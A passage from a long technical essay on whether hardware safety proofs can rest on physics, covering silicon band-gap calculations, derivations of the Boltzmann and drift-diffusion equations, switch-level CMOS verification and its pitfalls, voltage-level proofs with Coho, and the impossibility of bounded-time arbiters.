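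The next simplification is density functional theory. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density of the electrons in their lowest-energy state determines, in principle, every property of the system. The density depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are, whereas the wavefunction depends on three for each electron. Kohn and Lu Sham then showed how to find the density by solving equations for imaginary electrons that do not interact but move in an adjusted potential. One part of the adjustment, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown. The oldest approximation treats the electrons near each point as though they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. The functional provably exists, but any actual calculation uses an approximation that has no proven error bound for silicon and that physicists judge mainly by comparison with experiment.

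In a perfect, endless crystal, the potential repeats from one atom to the next. Felix Bloch proved in 1928 that each electron's wave function then takes a repeating form, labelled by a number k that plays the role of momentum. The allowed energies form bands with gaps between them. Bloch's theorem applies to single electrons in perfect crystals, but a real transistor has surfaces, impurities and electrons that repel one another.

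A toy example shows what a band is and how physicists simplify it further. Suppose an electron lives on a line of identical atoms spaced a apart, and can hop only between neighbours, with a strength t. Its energy is

E(k) = E₀ − 2t cos(ka)

where E₀ is the energy of an electron that stays on one atom. Near the bottom of the band, where ka is small, the cosine is close to 1 − (ka)²/2, and so

E(k) ≈ E₀ − 2t + ta²k²

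A free particle of mass m has energy ħ²k²/2m, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The electron therefore behaves like a free particle with an effective mass

m* = ħ²/(2ta²)

and the atoms drop out of the problem. Here the error is easy to calculate. At ka = 0.5 the formula overstates the energy above the bottom of the band by 2 per cent, and at ka = 1.5 by 21 per cent. Silicon's bands are more complicated, but the same check works if someone knows the bands. In practice engineers take the masses from experiment. An electron in silicon responds as though it had about 0.19 or 0.92 of its ordinary mass, depending on the direction of the force.

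### From moving electrons to a current

Physicists then stop treating electrons as waves and describe them statistically, with a function f that gives the number of electrons at each position and momentum. The Boltzmann transport equation says how f changes:

change in f = effect of motion + effect of electric force + effect of collisions

Electrons collide mostly with impurities and with the vibrations of the crystal. Physicists neglected these vibrations when they fixed the nuclei, but the vibrations are one of the main sources of electrical resistance. Physicists who use this equation assume that each collision is brief and independent of the others, and that the electric potential varies little over an electron's wavelength. They check both approximations mainly by experiment. In 2018 Samuel Poncé, Roxana Margine and Feliciano Giustino used the equation to calculate how readily electrons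 move through silicon, and reported excellent agreement with measurements. To get this agreement they had to correct the band structure beyond standard density functional theory, and they found that the effective masses mattered most.

Solving the Boltzmann equation for a whole transistor takes a lot of computing, so device engineers usually average over the electrons' momenta. The result is the drift-diffusion equations. In one dimension the current density J is

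J = qnμF + qD(dn/dx)

where q is the size of the electron's charge, n is the density of electrons and F is the electric field. The first term is drift, the electrons' response to the field, and its strength depends on their mobility μ. The second is diffusion from crowded regions to empty ones, with a coefficient D. Mathematicians have proved that equations of this form follow from simplified versions of the Boltzmann equation when electrons collide very often. In a real device the averaging is an approximation, which becomes worse as transistors shrink, because an electron may cross a very short one after only a few collisions.

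A circuit simulator needs something faster still. In a common kind of transistor, a voltage on a terminal called the gate draws electrons into a thin channel, and a voltage between the channel's two ends drives them along it. Let the channel have length L and width W. Let C be the gate's capacitance per unit area, V_G its voltage and V_T the threshold voltage at which the channel forms. At a point where the voltage in the channel is V, the mobile charge per unit area is C(V_G − V_T − V). Neglecting diffusion, the current is

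I = WμC(V_G − V_T − V)(dV/dx)

The same current flows through every point, so integrating from one end, where V = 0, to the other, where V = V_D, gives

I = μC(W/L)[(V_G − V_T)V_D − V_D²/2]

This formula holds while V_D is no more than V_G − V_T. Its derivation from the drift equation is valid, but it assumes that the mobility is constant and that the field along the channel is weak compared with the field across it. Both assumptions fail in short transistors. The formula predicts that halving the channel length doubles the current, but electrons in silicon reach a top speed of about 100 kilometres per second, after which a stronger field barely speeds them up.

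A compact model is a set of equations with fitted parameters that circuit simulators use to predict a transistor's currents and charges. BSIM, a widely used family of compact models from the University of California, Berkeley, keeps the general shape of equations like the one above and adds corrections for the charge carriers' top speed, leakage, temperature and many other effects. Engineers measure test transistors of several sizes and adjust the parameters, of which there can be hundreds, until the calculated curves match the measured ones. Physics suggests the form of many of the equations, but the parameter values come from this fit. The equations that circuit designers use therefore do not follow from fundamental physics the way a theorem follows from axioms. They are device premises, and so is the simpler description of a transistor as a switch.

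### Silicon's band gap

The band gap is the smallest energy that will free an electron from the crystal's bonds so that it can carry current. In silicon it is 1.17 eV near absolute zero and 1.12 eV at room temperature. Standard density functional theory gives about half that. In 1986 Mark Hybertsen and Steven Louie reported 0.52 eV from the uniform-gas approximation, and other standard versions of the theory give around 0.6 eV.

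A better functional would not necessarily fix this. Hohenberg and Kohn's theorem concerns the lowest-energy state, while the band gap is the energy needed to add one electron and remove another. Physicists commonly calculate the gap from the energies of Kohn and Sham's imaginary electrons, but even with the exact functional, that number would not equal the real gap.

Hybertsen and Louie obtained a gap of 1.29 eV with GW, a method that takes more computation because it calculates how the other electrons rearrange themselves around an added one. Later versions of GW have given about 1.1 to 1.4 eV, depending partly on how far the calculation feeds its results back into its inputs. More feedback does not reliably bring the result closer to the measured gap. Hybrid functionals, another approach, give values close to 1.2 eV. The most popular one contains a parameter that its developers chose by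 comparing results with experimental data, including band gaps.

These differences matter because the number of free electrons in pure silicon depends exponentially on the gap. It is roughly proportional to

e^(−E_g/2k_BT)

where E_g is the gap, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature 2k_BT is about 0.052 eV. A gap that is 0.65 eV too small therefore multiplies the predicted number of free electrons by nearly 300,000. Hybertsen and Louie's error of 0.12 eV, which is excellent by the standards of the field, still changes it by a factor of ten. In a transistor the added impurities supply most of the electrons, but the gap still strongly affects how much current leaks when the device is off.

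BSIM avoids the problem by using silicon's measured band gap. Its standard formula for the gap is 1.16 − 0.000702T²/(T + 1108) eV, with T in kelvin, which gives about 1.12 eV at room temperature. A proof that used BSIM as a premise would therefore include the results of laboratory measurements of silicon.

### Byrnes and Habryka on the missing derivations

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, defended Carroll's claim against Habryka. He accepted that nobody can simulate a transistor directly from the Standard Model, but said physicists know how quantum field theory reduces to quantum mechanics and chemistry, and how those reduce to the mechanics of solids and fluids. Each step loses accuracy, he said, but physicists can usually identify what the approximation leaves out and do a slightly better calculation if in doubt. For instance, nobody includes the gravitational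 attraction between water molecules when calculating water's freezing point, because a short calculation shows it is negligible.

Habryka replied that no general method produces these steps. The approximations that work for optical fibres differ from those for friction, fluids or semiconductors. Physicists often fill gaps between levels with measurements, and a model fitted at the higher level commonly predicts better than one derived from the lower level. He doubted that an expert who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could predict details such as Ice VII, a form of ice that appears under high pressure. Engineers also overbuild to suppress effects they can't model. He thought the gaps between levels would be fatal to formal verification.

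Byrnes then narrowed his claim. He expected that an impossibly powerful computer simulating water from the Standard Model, with no approximations, would get the right freezing point. His evidence was the precision of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light. Two very different measurements of its basic constant agree to one part in 100 million, and predictions for helium atoms agree with experiment to parts per million. He thought it very hard to invent a new force that would affect water without changing any of these measurements.

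He also addressed the suspicion that physicists adjust their approximations until they get the right answer. He knew from his work on molecular simulation that this could happen, but he offered band gaps as evidence that researchers in the field generally resist it. For decades everyone knew that density functional theory gave gaps that were too small. If researchers had been adjusting their methods to match experiment, the published gaps would have been right. Corrections that served only to enlarge the gap were not generally accepted.

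The band gap supports Byrnes about honesty. It also supports him about the laws, since better treatments of the same electrons bring the answer much closer to the measured one. But physicists knew that the early values were too small because they had measured silicon. They would have had trouble telling from the various GW results alone whether the true gap was nearer 1.1 or 1.4 eV. A safety proof needs a bound that someone can justify for the specific device, and knowing that a method usually gives values that are too small does not provide one. Habryka is right about this, and Byrnes said he probably agreed with him about formal verification.

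A designer can work around this gap by leaving out the derivation from quantum theory and assuming that a transistor's current lies within a measured range, as the latch designer assumed a minimum stiffness. The proof then holds as long as the current stays within that range. But the designer has no assurance from quantum theory that it will do so at temperatures, voltages or ages that nobody tested, and an adversary will look for failures under those conditions.

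### Molecular chaos as an axiom

Omohundro would fill gaps in the derivation by taking unproved steps, such as molecular chaos, as axioms. He named one other large gap, between the deterministic equations of quantum theory and statistical statements about measurements. Physicists usually explain that step by decoherence, the loss of quantum interference through contact with the surroundings.

In a gas, let f(v) be the density of particles with velocity v at some place, and let f₂(v₁, v₂) be the density of pairs about to collide there with velocities v₁ and v₂. Molecular chaos is the assumption that

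f₂(v₁, v₂) = f(v₁)f(v₂)

so that knowing one particle's velocity gives no information about the other's. With it, Ludwig Boltzmann could write an equation for f alone. It cannot be a law of motion like Newton's, because it is false of some gases that obey Newton's laws perfectly. Let a gas escape from one corner of a box and fill it, and then reverse the velocity of every molecule. The gas will retrace its path and gather in the corner again. Energy is conserved throughout, but the molecules are now heading for collisions that their shared past has arranged, so their velocities are no longer independent.

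Omohundro's doubt that an adversary could arrange matter like this is surely justified for the air in a room, since nobody can aim 10²⁵ molecules. It is less justified for smaller or better-controlled systems. In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn used a radio pulse to bring atomic nuclei that had drifted out of step back into step, and they emitted a signal he called a spin echo. Engineers who build quantum computers likewise work hard to prevent decoherence.

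Molecular chaos is therefore better classed as an environment premise than as a law. Listing it among the laws of physics in a proof would hide the assumption an adversary has most reason to attack.

### Hilbert's sixth problem and the cost of rigour

A theorem can sometimes replace the axiom, though for gases this took more than a century. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of open problems, the sixth of which was to base physics on axioms, as mathematicians do with geometry. Part of this problem was to derive the equations of fluids from the motion of atoms, using Boltzmann's equation as an intermediate step.

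Oscar Lanford derived Boltzmann's equation in 1975, but only for a fraction of the average time between a particle's collisions. A gas starts to behave like a fluid only after its particles have collided many times, so his result could not be used to derive the fluid equations. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this limit in 2024 for particles in unbounded space. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) extended the proof to a box whose opposite sides join up, so that a particle leaving on the right re-enters on the left, and combined it with existing results about Boltzmann's equation to derive two standard sets of fluid equations, compressible Euler and incompressible Navier-Stokes-Fourier. The box caused new difficulties because a fixed number of particles can keep colliding in it, whereas in open space they can collide only a limited number of times before they fly apart.

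The particles are identical hard spheres that obey Newton's laws and bounce without losing energy. Their starting positions and velocities are random, and independent except that no two spheres may overlap. Deng and colleagues prove from these assumptions that groups of particles remain almost independent later on. In effect, they derive later chaos from chaos at the start, which is a much weaker assumption than Omohundro's axiom. But the result is statistical, so it does not cover every starting arrangement. The reversed gas is one of the exceptions.

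The proof also requires the spheres to become more numerous and smaller together. If there are N of them with diameter ε in a three-dimensional box of side 1, the product Nε² stays equal to a fixed collision rate α. The spheres then fill a share of the box proportional to Nε³ = αε, which shrinks to zero, so the gas is extremely thin. To reach the fluid equations, Deng and colleagues let α grow as well, but only very slowly. Their main theorem requires

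max(1, α) × max(1, A) × max(1, t) ≪ √(log |log ε|)

where t is the duration, A limits the size and roughness of the solution, and ≪ means "much smaller than".

Air in a box one metre across is far from meeting this condition. Its molecules are about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide, so the right-hand side is about 1.75. The box holds about 2.5 × 10²⁵ of them, so α is more than three million. The theorem therefore gives no error bound for ordinary air, although Boltzmann's equation describes air very well in experiments. Deng and colleagues remark that improving the condition seems hard with their methods.

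Specialists regard the work as a major achievement. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau and two co-authors, 2026) is a long exposition of it, and Deng won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026. The official citation, in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026), specifies that the derivation is for "rarefied gases". Deng and colleagues say that they have completed the programme Hilbert outlined for fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng* more cautiously credits them with solving part of the problem. That seems the better description, since Hilbert asked for axioms for physics in general and most real fluids are not thin gases of hard spheres.

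Electrons in silicon meet almost none of the theorem's conditions. They obey quantum theory, which forbids two of them to occupy the same state, and they repel one another at a distance. They collide mainly with impurities and vibrations, losing energy to the crystal, while an outside voltage drives them. There may also be too few of them, because the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many particles, and a channel 20 nanometres long and 50 wide holds only about a hundred mobile electrons when the transistor is on.

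A closer result came in 2000, when László Erdős and Horng-Tzer Yau derived a version of Boltzmann's equation from the Schrödinger equation. They considered a single quantum particle moving through a weak random potential, which is a reasonable picture of an electron among impurities. But their model doesn't include other electrons, vibrations or a gate.

### Physics in Lean

Omohundro cited existing work on chemistry as a start on translating engineering into Lean. In *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*, Maxwell Bobbin and colleagues formalised two theories of how gas molecules stick to a surface, along with some gas laws and equations of motion. The simpler of the two, Irving Langmuir's, assumes that molecules land on free sites at a rate proportional to the pressure p and leave occupied sites at a constant rate each. When the two flows balance, the occupied share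 of the surface is

Kp/(1 + Kp)

where K is the ratio of the two rate constants. Lean checks the algebra, and the physical assumptions appear as explicit hypotheses. While writing the proofs, Bobbin and colleagues found that they had to add mathematical conditions that the original publications had not stated. That is a real benefit, but K still comes from measurements on the surface in question.

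PhysLean, also called Physlib, is the largest effort to build a general library of physics in Lean. It was started by Joseph Tooby-Smith, one of Krippendorf's co-authors, and includes parts of classical mechanics, electromagnetism, relativity, quantum mechanics and particle physics. The closest it comes to a transistor appears to be the model of an electron hopping along a line of atoms, which has a cosine-shaped band. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published Lean derivation of silicon's band structure, of the drift-diffusion equations from a Boltzmann equation, or of a compact model such as BSIM.

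The derivation of the transistor's current from the drift equation would be easy to formalise, because it needs only one integral, which Lean's mathematical library can already handle. A formal version would list constant mobility and a weak field along the channel as hypotheses, so a reader could see that the theorem doesn't apply to the shortest transistors. Formalising the proof by Deng and colleagues would be a far larger job, and the checked theorem would still be about hard spheres, not the electrons in a transistor.

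## Proofs that treat transistors as switches

The switch model describes a transistor only by whether it connects two wires. Designers of digital circuits rarely need to know more, such as exactly how much current flows through it. In the 1980s, Mike Gordon's group at the University of Cambridge used this model as the lowest layer of machine-checked proofs about hardware. In *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, Paulson (2023) recalls that Gordon once left him a preprint titled something like "A very simple model of CMOS". CMOS, the technology behind nearly all modern processors, pairs two types of transistor that switch on under opposite conditions.

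Gordon wrote his proofs in higher-order logic, which allows statements about functions and relations as well as individual objects, so a signal that changes over time can be represented as a function from times to values. *Hardware verification using higher-order logic* (Camilleri, Gordon and Melham, 1986) explains the method and applies it to an adder and to a circuit that computes factorials.

### Proving that an inverter inverts

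In the simple switch model every wire has one of two values, T for a high voltage or F for a low one. Each component is a relation, which states what combinations of values its wires can have:

- Power(p) means p = T.
- Ground(p) means p = F.
- N(g, a, b), an n-type transistor, means that if g = T then a = b.
- P(g, a, b), a p-type transistor, means that if g = F then a = b.

Here g is the wire at the transistor's gate terminal (not a logic gate), and a and b are the wires at the two ends of the channel. When the transistor is off, the relation does not constrain a and b, because their values then depend on whatever else they are connected to.

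To describe a whole circuit, Gordon joined the relations of its components with "and", since the wires must satisfy all of them at once. For wires inside the circuit he wrote only that some suitable values exist. An inverter, the circuit that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, has a p-type transistor between power and the output o, and an n-type transistor between the output and ground. The input i controls both:

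Inverter(i, o) means that there are values p and q such that Power(p) and P(i, p, o) and N(i, o, q) and Ground(q)

The proof that o is the opposite of i has five steps:

1. Replace each name by its definition. There are values p and q such that p = T, and if i = F then p = o, and if i = T then o = q, and q = F.
2. Substitute T for p and F for q, which removes both from the description. What remains is: if i = F then o = T, and if i = T then o = F.
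3. Suppose i = T. The first condition then says nothing, and the second gives o = F.
4. Suppose i = F. The second condition then says nothing, and the first gives o = T.
5. These are the only two cases, so o = not i.

The same four definitions are enough to verify a full adder, a circuit of 24 transistors that adds two bits and a carry. That proof goes through the eight possible inputs one by one. Two of the transistors carry signals in both directions, which is easy to describe with relations but awkward if every component has to be a function from inputs to outputs. A further proof, by induction, shows that a chain of these adders correctly adds numbers of any length. It covers a 64-bit adder, which has 1,536 transistors, without examining each transistor separately.

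All four definitions are device premises, and they don't mention the supply voltage, the size of the transistors or even electric charge.

### Short circuits that meet every specification

If a designer accidentally joins a wire x to both power and ground, the description of the circuit includes both x = T and x = F, and from this contradiction one can prove that the circuit is a correct adder, or a correct processor. Winskel, in *Models and logic of MOS circuits*, called this a major deficiency of Gordon's approach, though he thought the approach natural and useful in many cases. In a real chip, the wire would carry a large current and either melt or settle at some voltage between high and low.

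One remedy is to prove separately that at least one combination of values satisfies the description, but this check misses some faults. Suppose the designer joins the output of an inverter to power. The description then includes both o = not i and o = T, which are consistent because i = F and o = T satisfy them. They also imply that i = F, so one can prove that the input will never be at a high voltage. In the real circuit, someone could easily apply a high voltage to the input, and the n-type transistor would then connect power to ground.

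Camilleri and colleagues discussed a stronger check, which requires every input to have some output that satisfies the description. It catches the faulty inverter, because no output is possible when i = T. Winskel objected that this only works if the designer knows which wires are inputs and which are outputs, but current can flow through a transistor in either direction. He also pointed out that voltages between high and low can occur harmlessly in working designs.

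Winskel (1987), in *Relating two models of hardware*, proposed that specifications should contain two kinds of requirement. Some properties must hold in everything the circuit can do, and others must hold in at least one thing it can do. In the simple model, a short circuit can't do anything, so it meets every requirement of the first kind and none of the second. Including both kinds therefore rules out short circuits, but somebody has to remember to do it. That matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, in which a checker accepts proofs that no person has read.

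### A buffer that works only with ideal switches

The other problem involves no contradiction. A buffer is a circuit that copies its input to its output. Suppose a designer tries to make one by taking an inverter and swapping the transistors, so that the n-type is next to the supply and the p-type is next to ground:

Buffer(i, o) means that there are values p and q such that Power(p) and N(i, p, o) and P(i, o, q) and Ground(q)

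The same steps as before show that if i = T then o = T, and if i = F then o = F. So o = i, and the buffer is provably correct.

A real n-type transistor conducts well only while the voltage on its gate is higher than the voltage at the lower end of its channel by at least the threshold voltage. Let the supply be 1.0 V and the threshold 0.3 V. With the input at 1.0 V, the n-type transistor charges the output from 0 V upwards. When the output reaches 0.7 V, the difference is down to 0.3 V and the transistor switches off. The p-type transistor has the opposite trouble. With the input at 0 V it pulls the output down, and it switches off when the output reaches 0.3 V. (Real transistors switch off gradually, so leakage would slowly push both voltages a little further.)

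Suppose the next circuit reads 0.25 V or below as 0 and 0.75 V or above as 1. Neither 0.7 V nor 0.3 V falls in either range, so the buffer never outputs a valid 0 or 1.

A second buffer of the same kind, connected after the first, receives an input of either 0.7 V or 0.3 V. If its output starts at 0 V, an input of 0.7 V raises it only to 0.4 V. When the input changes to 0.3 V, the p-type transistor would conduct only if the output were above 0.6 V, so the output stays at 0.4 V from then on, whichever input the buffer receives. In the switch model, two buffers in a row still copy their input perfectly.

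The false premise is the definition of N, which makes a and b equal whenever g is high. An n-type transistor passes a low voltage well but weakens a high one, and a p-type does the reverse. The ordinary inverter works because each of its transistors only has to pass the voltage it passes well. Camilleri and colleagues used a CMOS exclusive-or gate to illustrate the dangers of inaccurate models.

### The static discipline

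Digital designers avoid weak levels by following the static discipline, the rule that a gate given valid input voltages must produce valid output voltages, with a margin for noise. The margin comes from setting stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. For example:

| | Counts as 0 | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At a gate's output | 0.10 V or below | 0.90 V or above |
| At a gate's input | 0.25 V or below | 0.75 V or above |

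The noise margin is the difference between the output limit and the input limit, here 0.15 V for both 0 and 1. If one gate puts out 0.90 V and interference takes away 0.15 V on the way, the next gate still reads a 1. That gate must then put out a fully valid voltage of its own, so noise doesn't build up from gate to gate. A plain wire doesn't meet this requirement, because 0.75 V at one end gives 0.75 V at the other. An inverter has to amplify, because when its input rises by 0.5 V, from 0.25 V to 0.75 V, its output must fall by at least 0.8 V, from 0.90 V or more to 0.10 V or less.

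The discipline allows a simple proof that connects voltages to logic. Suppose that a circuit's inputs are valid, every gate obeys the discipline, noise never exceeds 0.15 V, and no signal loops back to an earlier gate. Then the first gates produce valid outputs, so the gates they feed receive valid inputs and produce valid outputs too, and so on through the circuit. Once the voltages have settled, the designer can ignore them and reason with 0s and 1s.

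The last step is to show that each type of gate obeys the discipline. The inverter does so with the same 1.0 V supply and 0.3 V thresholds at which the buffer fails. An input of 0.25 V or less leaves the n-type transistor off and the p-type on, so the output rises to 1.0 V. An input of 0.75 V or more turns the n-type on and the p-type off, so the output falls to 0 V.

This conclusion doesn't depend on a threshold of exactly 0.3 V. Suppose both thresholds are only 0.2 V, and the input is 0.25 V. The n-type transistor now conducts slightly. In the simple current formula derived from the drift equation, let K stand for μC(W/L), and assume that both transistors have the same K. The n-type current levels off at K × 0.05²/2. If the output is x volts below the supply, the p-type current is K(0.55x − x²/2). The output settles where the two currents are equal:

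0.55x − x²/2 = 0.00125

which gives x ≈ 0.002, so the output is about 0.998 V and still a valid 1. A designer can prove the property for a whole range of thresholds, much as the latch designer allowed for a range of spring stiffness.

The supply voltage is a premise about the environment. If an attacker lowers it to 0.85 V, no inverter can output 0.90 V, and part of the noise margin is lost even without noise. The discipline also sets no limit on how long a gate may take to settle, and some circuits with feedback can't always settle in time.

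### Repairs to the switch model

Several researchers looked for models that would rule out the bad buffer without using exact voltages. Michael Fourman suggested a third value, X, for a level too weak to control another transistor reliably. An n-type transistor with a high gate then passes a low value unchanged, but may turn a high value into X. For the bad buffer with a high input, one can prove only that the output is not low, so the false theorem no longer follows. One can still prove the ordinary inverter correct.

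Tony Hoare's version keeps T and F but records separately whether each wire is strongly driven. One can still prove that the bad buffer's output equals its input, but not that the output is strongly driven. A proof in the simple model carries over, so only the strengths need extra work. In *Partial correctness of C-MOS switching circuits* (1988), Hoare and Gordon explored using logical methods from software to design such circuits, and examined what could still go wrong. A short circuit is still a contradiction in both Fourman's model and Hoare's, so a designer has to rule it out with a separate proof.

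Randal Bryant had already introduced a finer scale of strengths in *A Switch-Level Simulation Model for Integrated Logic Circuits* (1981), to simulate circuits that Boolean logic gates describe badly. An example is the inverter in the older NMOS technology, which has no p-type transistors. A resistor permanently connects the output to power, and an n-type transistor connects it to ground when the input is high. The output is then connected to both at once, which would be a contradiction in the simple model.

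Winskel justified Bryant's strengths with Ohm's law. Suppose the resistor has a resistance of 20 kilohms, the transistor has 1 kilohm when it is on, and the supply is 1.0 V. The output voltage is

1.0 × 1/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.05 V

which is a valid 0. Bryant's model gets this result without the arithmetic, by the rule that a signal through a much smaller resistance overrides one through a larger resistance. A signal from power or ground likewise overrides charge stored on a wire, and a large stored charge overrides a small one.

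Under the rule for components in series, a signal is as strong as the weakest component, so ten identical transistors count as strong as one. But their resistances add up to 10 kilohms, which makes the output 10/30 of a volt, or about 0.33 V, and that is not a valid 0. Winskel recognised that "very large" is a vague term and wrote that the ranks must be far enough apart that the number of resistances in series makes no real difference. This is another premise about the device, and somebody has to check it for each design.

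Bryant's model was made for simulation and gave no way to derive a circuit's behaviour from the behaviour of its separate parts. Winskel built a version that does. In his model, a wire can be high, low, connected to both power and ground, or connected to nothing, so describing a short circuit no longer produces a contradiction from which anything can be proved. He covered only steady states and ignored the possibility that a circuit might never reach one.

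Winskel then asked when Gordon's simpler proofs are safe to use. They agree with the richer model if every hidden wire gets a definite high or low value from a source inside the circuit, or from a connection to a wire that isn't hidden. For example, suppose an n-type and a p-type transistor both connect wires a and b, and their gates are joined to a hidden wire that nothing drives. In the simple model the hidden wire is either high, and the n-type transistor conducts, or low, and the p-type does, so a = b. In the richer model the hidden wire may be neither, so a = b doesn't follow.

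Winskel thought that many practical circuits would meet his condition. But checking the condition uses the more complicated model, so it loses some of the simple model's benefit. He also wrote that researchers needed to work out how all these models relate to quantitative physics before anyone could prove a design correct "assuming only the correctness of its layout".

### Proofs about voltages and currents

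Keith Hanna and Neil Daeche were early advocates of higher-order logic for hardware, as Melham (2010) notes in *Hardware Verification using Higher Order Logic*. Hanna later replaced truth values with voltages and currents. He described a transistor by inequalities that bound its current for given voltages, and combined them with Kirchhoff's current law. The inverter calculation with two thresholds is a small example of this reasoning. The inequalities are premises about the device, but they are weaker and more believable than "a = b" because they can allow for differences between transistors.

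Proofs about memory and timing need a model that includes time, because both depend on what happens before a circuit settles. A simple model can include time by giving every gate a delay of one unit. Gordon did this for a register made of six gates, but his first correctness statement and its proof were wrong, and the automatic tool Mona found a counterexample. Even a correct proof would have assumed that all six gates have the same delay, which is not true of real gates.

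Mark Greenstreet, at the University of British Columbia, worked with continuous time and voltage instead. For each wire in a circuit he could write a differential equation:

capacitance × rate of change of voltage = current in − current out

The equation combines conservation of charge with a device premise about how much charge the wire stores per volt. The currents come from a transistor model. *How Fast Will the Flip Flop?* (Greenstreet and Cahoon, 1994) studies a toggle, a circuit of nine transistors that changes state once per clock cycle. It uses a simple transistor model like those in the circuit simulator SPICE, and shows how to find the lowest and highest workable clock frequencies from the shape of the solutions. The paper describes its work as an experimental investigation. Greenstreet's *Verifying Safety Properties of Differential Equations* then verifies that a toggle described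 by such equations meets a specification written in discrete steps.

To cover every starting state in one proof, Greenstreet's group wrote a tool called Coho that calculates a region certain to contain every voltage the circuit can reach. As Yan and Greenstreet (2007), in *Circuit Level Verification of a High-Speed Toggle*, explained, it replaces the curved equations by straight-line bounds within small neighbourhoods. For example, consider an n-type transistor with a gate voltage of 1.0 V and a threshold of 0.3 V, which is draining a wire at voltage V. The simple formula gives a current of

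K(0.7V − V²/2)

Between 0.2 V and 0.4 V, this current lies within 0.0025K of the straight line K(0.4V + 0.0425). A calculation that allows any current within that distance of the line therefore includes the true current. The region it finds is slightly too large, but if the whole region is safe, so is the circuit the equations describe. This is a sound abstraction in the sense of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and it has the certified error bound that the table-tennis simulation lacked.

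Each additional wire has its own voltage, which adds a dimension to the region. Coho stores the region as a set of two-dimensional projections, one for each chosen pair of voltages, and uses exact fractions so that rounding errors can't invalidate the result.

Input signals also vary, since no two rising edges have quite the same shape. *Verifying an Arbiter Circuit* (Yan and Greenstreet, 2008) accounts for this with Brockett's annulus, a ring on a graph of voltage against its rate of change. A signal that rises and falls traces a loop on this graph, and a single proof covers every signal whose loop stays inside the ring. Yan and Greenstreet used this method to prove that an arbiter, a circuit that decides between two competing requests, never grants both at once and answers an uncontested request within a bounded time.

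Work with Coho also exposed a design flaw in a toggle, so these proofs can be useful in practice. Yan and Greenstreet proposed running the tool when engineers add a new cell, a small circuit that designers reuse many times, to their library. That seems the most sensible time to run it. Engineers could use differential equations to prove that each cell behaves digitally, then use ordinary logic for the rest of the proof. The result would still depend on the transistor equations, whose parameters are fitted to measurements, and on the assumption that nearby wires don't disturb a cell more than the proof allows.

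Analogue circuits, such as amplifiers, can't be simplified this way, because their exact voltages matter at every stage. In 2018 Tarraf and Hedrich still called the formal verification of analogue circuits at transistor level an open problem. Their method samples a circuit's behaviour at SPICE accuracy, builds a simpler model from the samples, and verifies that model. They prove properties of the simpler model, but their evidence that it matches the transistor equations is a comparison with some simulations.

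Automatic solvers can also search transistor circuits for one specific fault. When a signal from a 1.2 V part of a chip feeds an inverter with a 3.3 V supply, the 2.1 V difference keeps the p-type transistor on when it should be off. Current then leaks from power to ground, unless the designer has inserted a circuit called a level shifter. The simple switch model cannot represent this fault because it records the signal only as T. A solver that treats voltages as numbers and transistor states as true or false can look for a combination of values that fits both the circuit and the fault. If there is none, the fault is impossible in the model.

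As of October 2026, no published proof appears to cover a whole modern processor at the level of transistor currents. Proofs about processors usually start from more abstract descriptions. For example, *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988) relates the two most abstract descriptions of the chip, both well above the transistor level.

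## Arbiters and the proof that some digital guarantees are impossible

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of two signals came first. Computers need one wherever two parts with separate clocks may request the same resource, such as shared memory, at the same time. Yan and Greenstreet proved a time limit for their arbiter, but only for uncontested requests. Other researchers have proved from very general physical premises that no arbiter can have such a limit for competing requests.

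Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, describes the ideal arbiter as a judge of two-person races. Each runner presses a button on finishing. If one presses clearly before the other, the arbiter must name that runner. If the presses are very close together, it may name either. In both cases, it must name exactly one runner within a fixed time. Even with the leeway in close races, this specification is impossible to meet.

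### A circuit stuck between 0 and 1

Two inverters connected in a ring can store a bit. If one puts out a 1, the other puts out a 0, and each holds the other in place. But an inverter's output voltage falls continuously as its input rises, so the two inverters also hold each other in place at some intermediate voltage. Greaves, in *Metastability Theory*, compares this state to a pencil balanced on a razor blade. The smallest imbalance grows until the ring falls to 0 or 1, but this can take a long time. This lingering between 0 and 1 is called metastability, and it has no maximum duration.

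A flip-flop, the circuit that captures a bit at the tick of a clock, contains such a ring. Designers normally make sure its input is steady around each tick. They can't do this when the input comes from a keyboard, a sensor or a chip with its own clock, because such an input may change at any moment.

Chaney and Molnar (1973), in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits*, published photographs of what happens when a flip-flop's clock signal is switched off just as its data input is changing. In a five-minute exposure of an oscilloscope screen, the output of a commercial flip-flop hovered between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. A flip-flop made from another family of gates swung back and forth several times before it settled. Chaney and Molnar reported that computers from several manufacturers were failing at significant rates because of such events. They knew of no flip-flop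 on sale whose specifications would let a buyer predict how often these failures would occur.

Lecture notes from Portland State University (2023) describe a similar experiment. A pulse splits in two, and one half travels through a cable of adjustable length, so the experimenter can choose which half reaches the flip-flop first. Lengthening the cable by 1 mm delays the pulse by only a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) but considerably changes the picture on the oscilloscope.

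### Why no arbiter always decides in time

The medieval puzzle of Buridan's ass concerns a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, turned it into a claim about physics: nobody can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if it depends on a continuously varying input. L. R. Marino had already proved a version for circuits in 1981. For an arbiter, the argument goes as follows:

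1. Choose a deadline. Let the starting state include the gap between the two arrival times. The arbiter's output voltage at the deadline depends continuously on the starting state, so a small enough change in the gap makes only a small change in the voltage.
2. The possible starting states are connected. The gap can vary smoothly from "A well before B" to "B well before A" without skipping any value.
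3. At one extreme the arbiter has decided for A by the deadline, and at the other it has decided for B.
4. The voltages that mean "A" and the voltages that mean "B" form separate regions, with invalid voltages between them.
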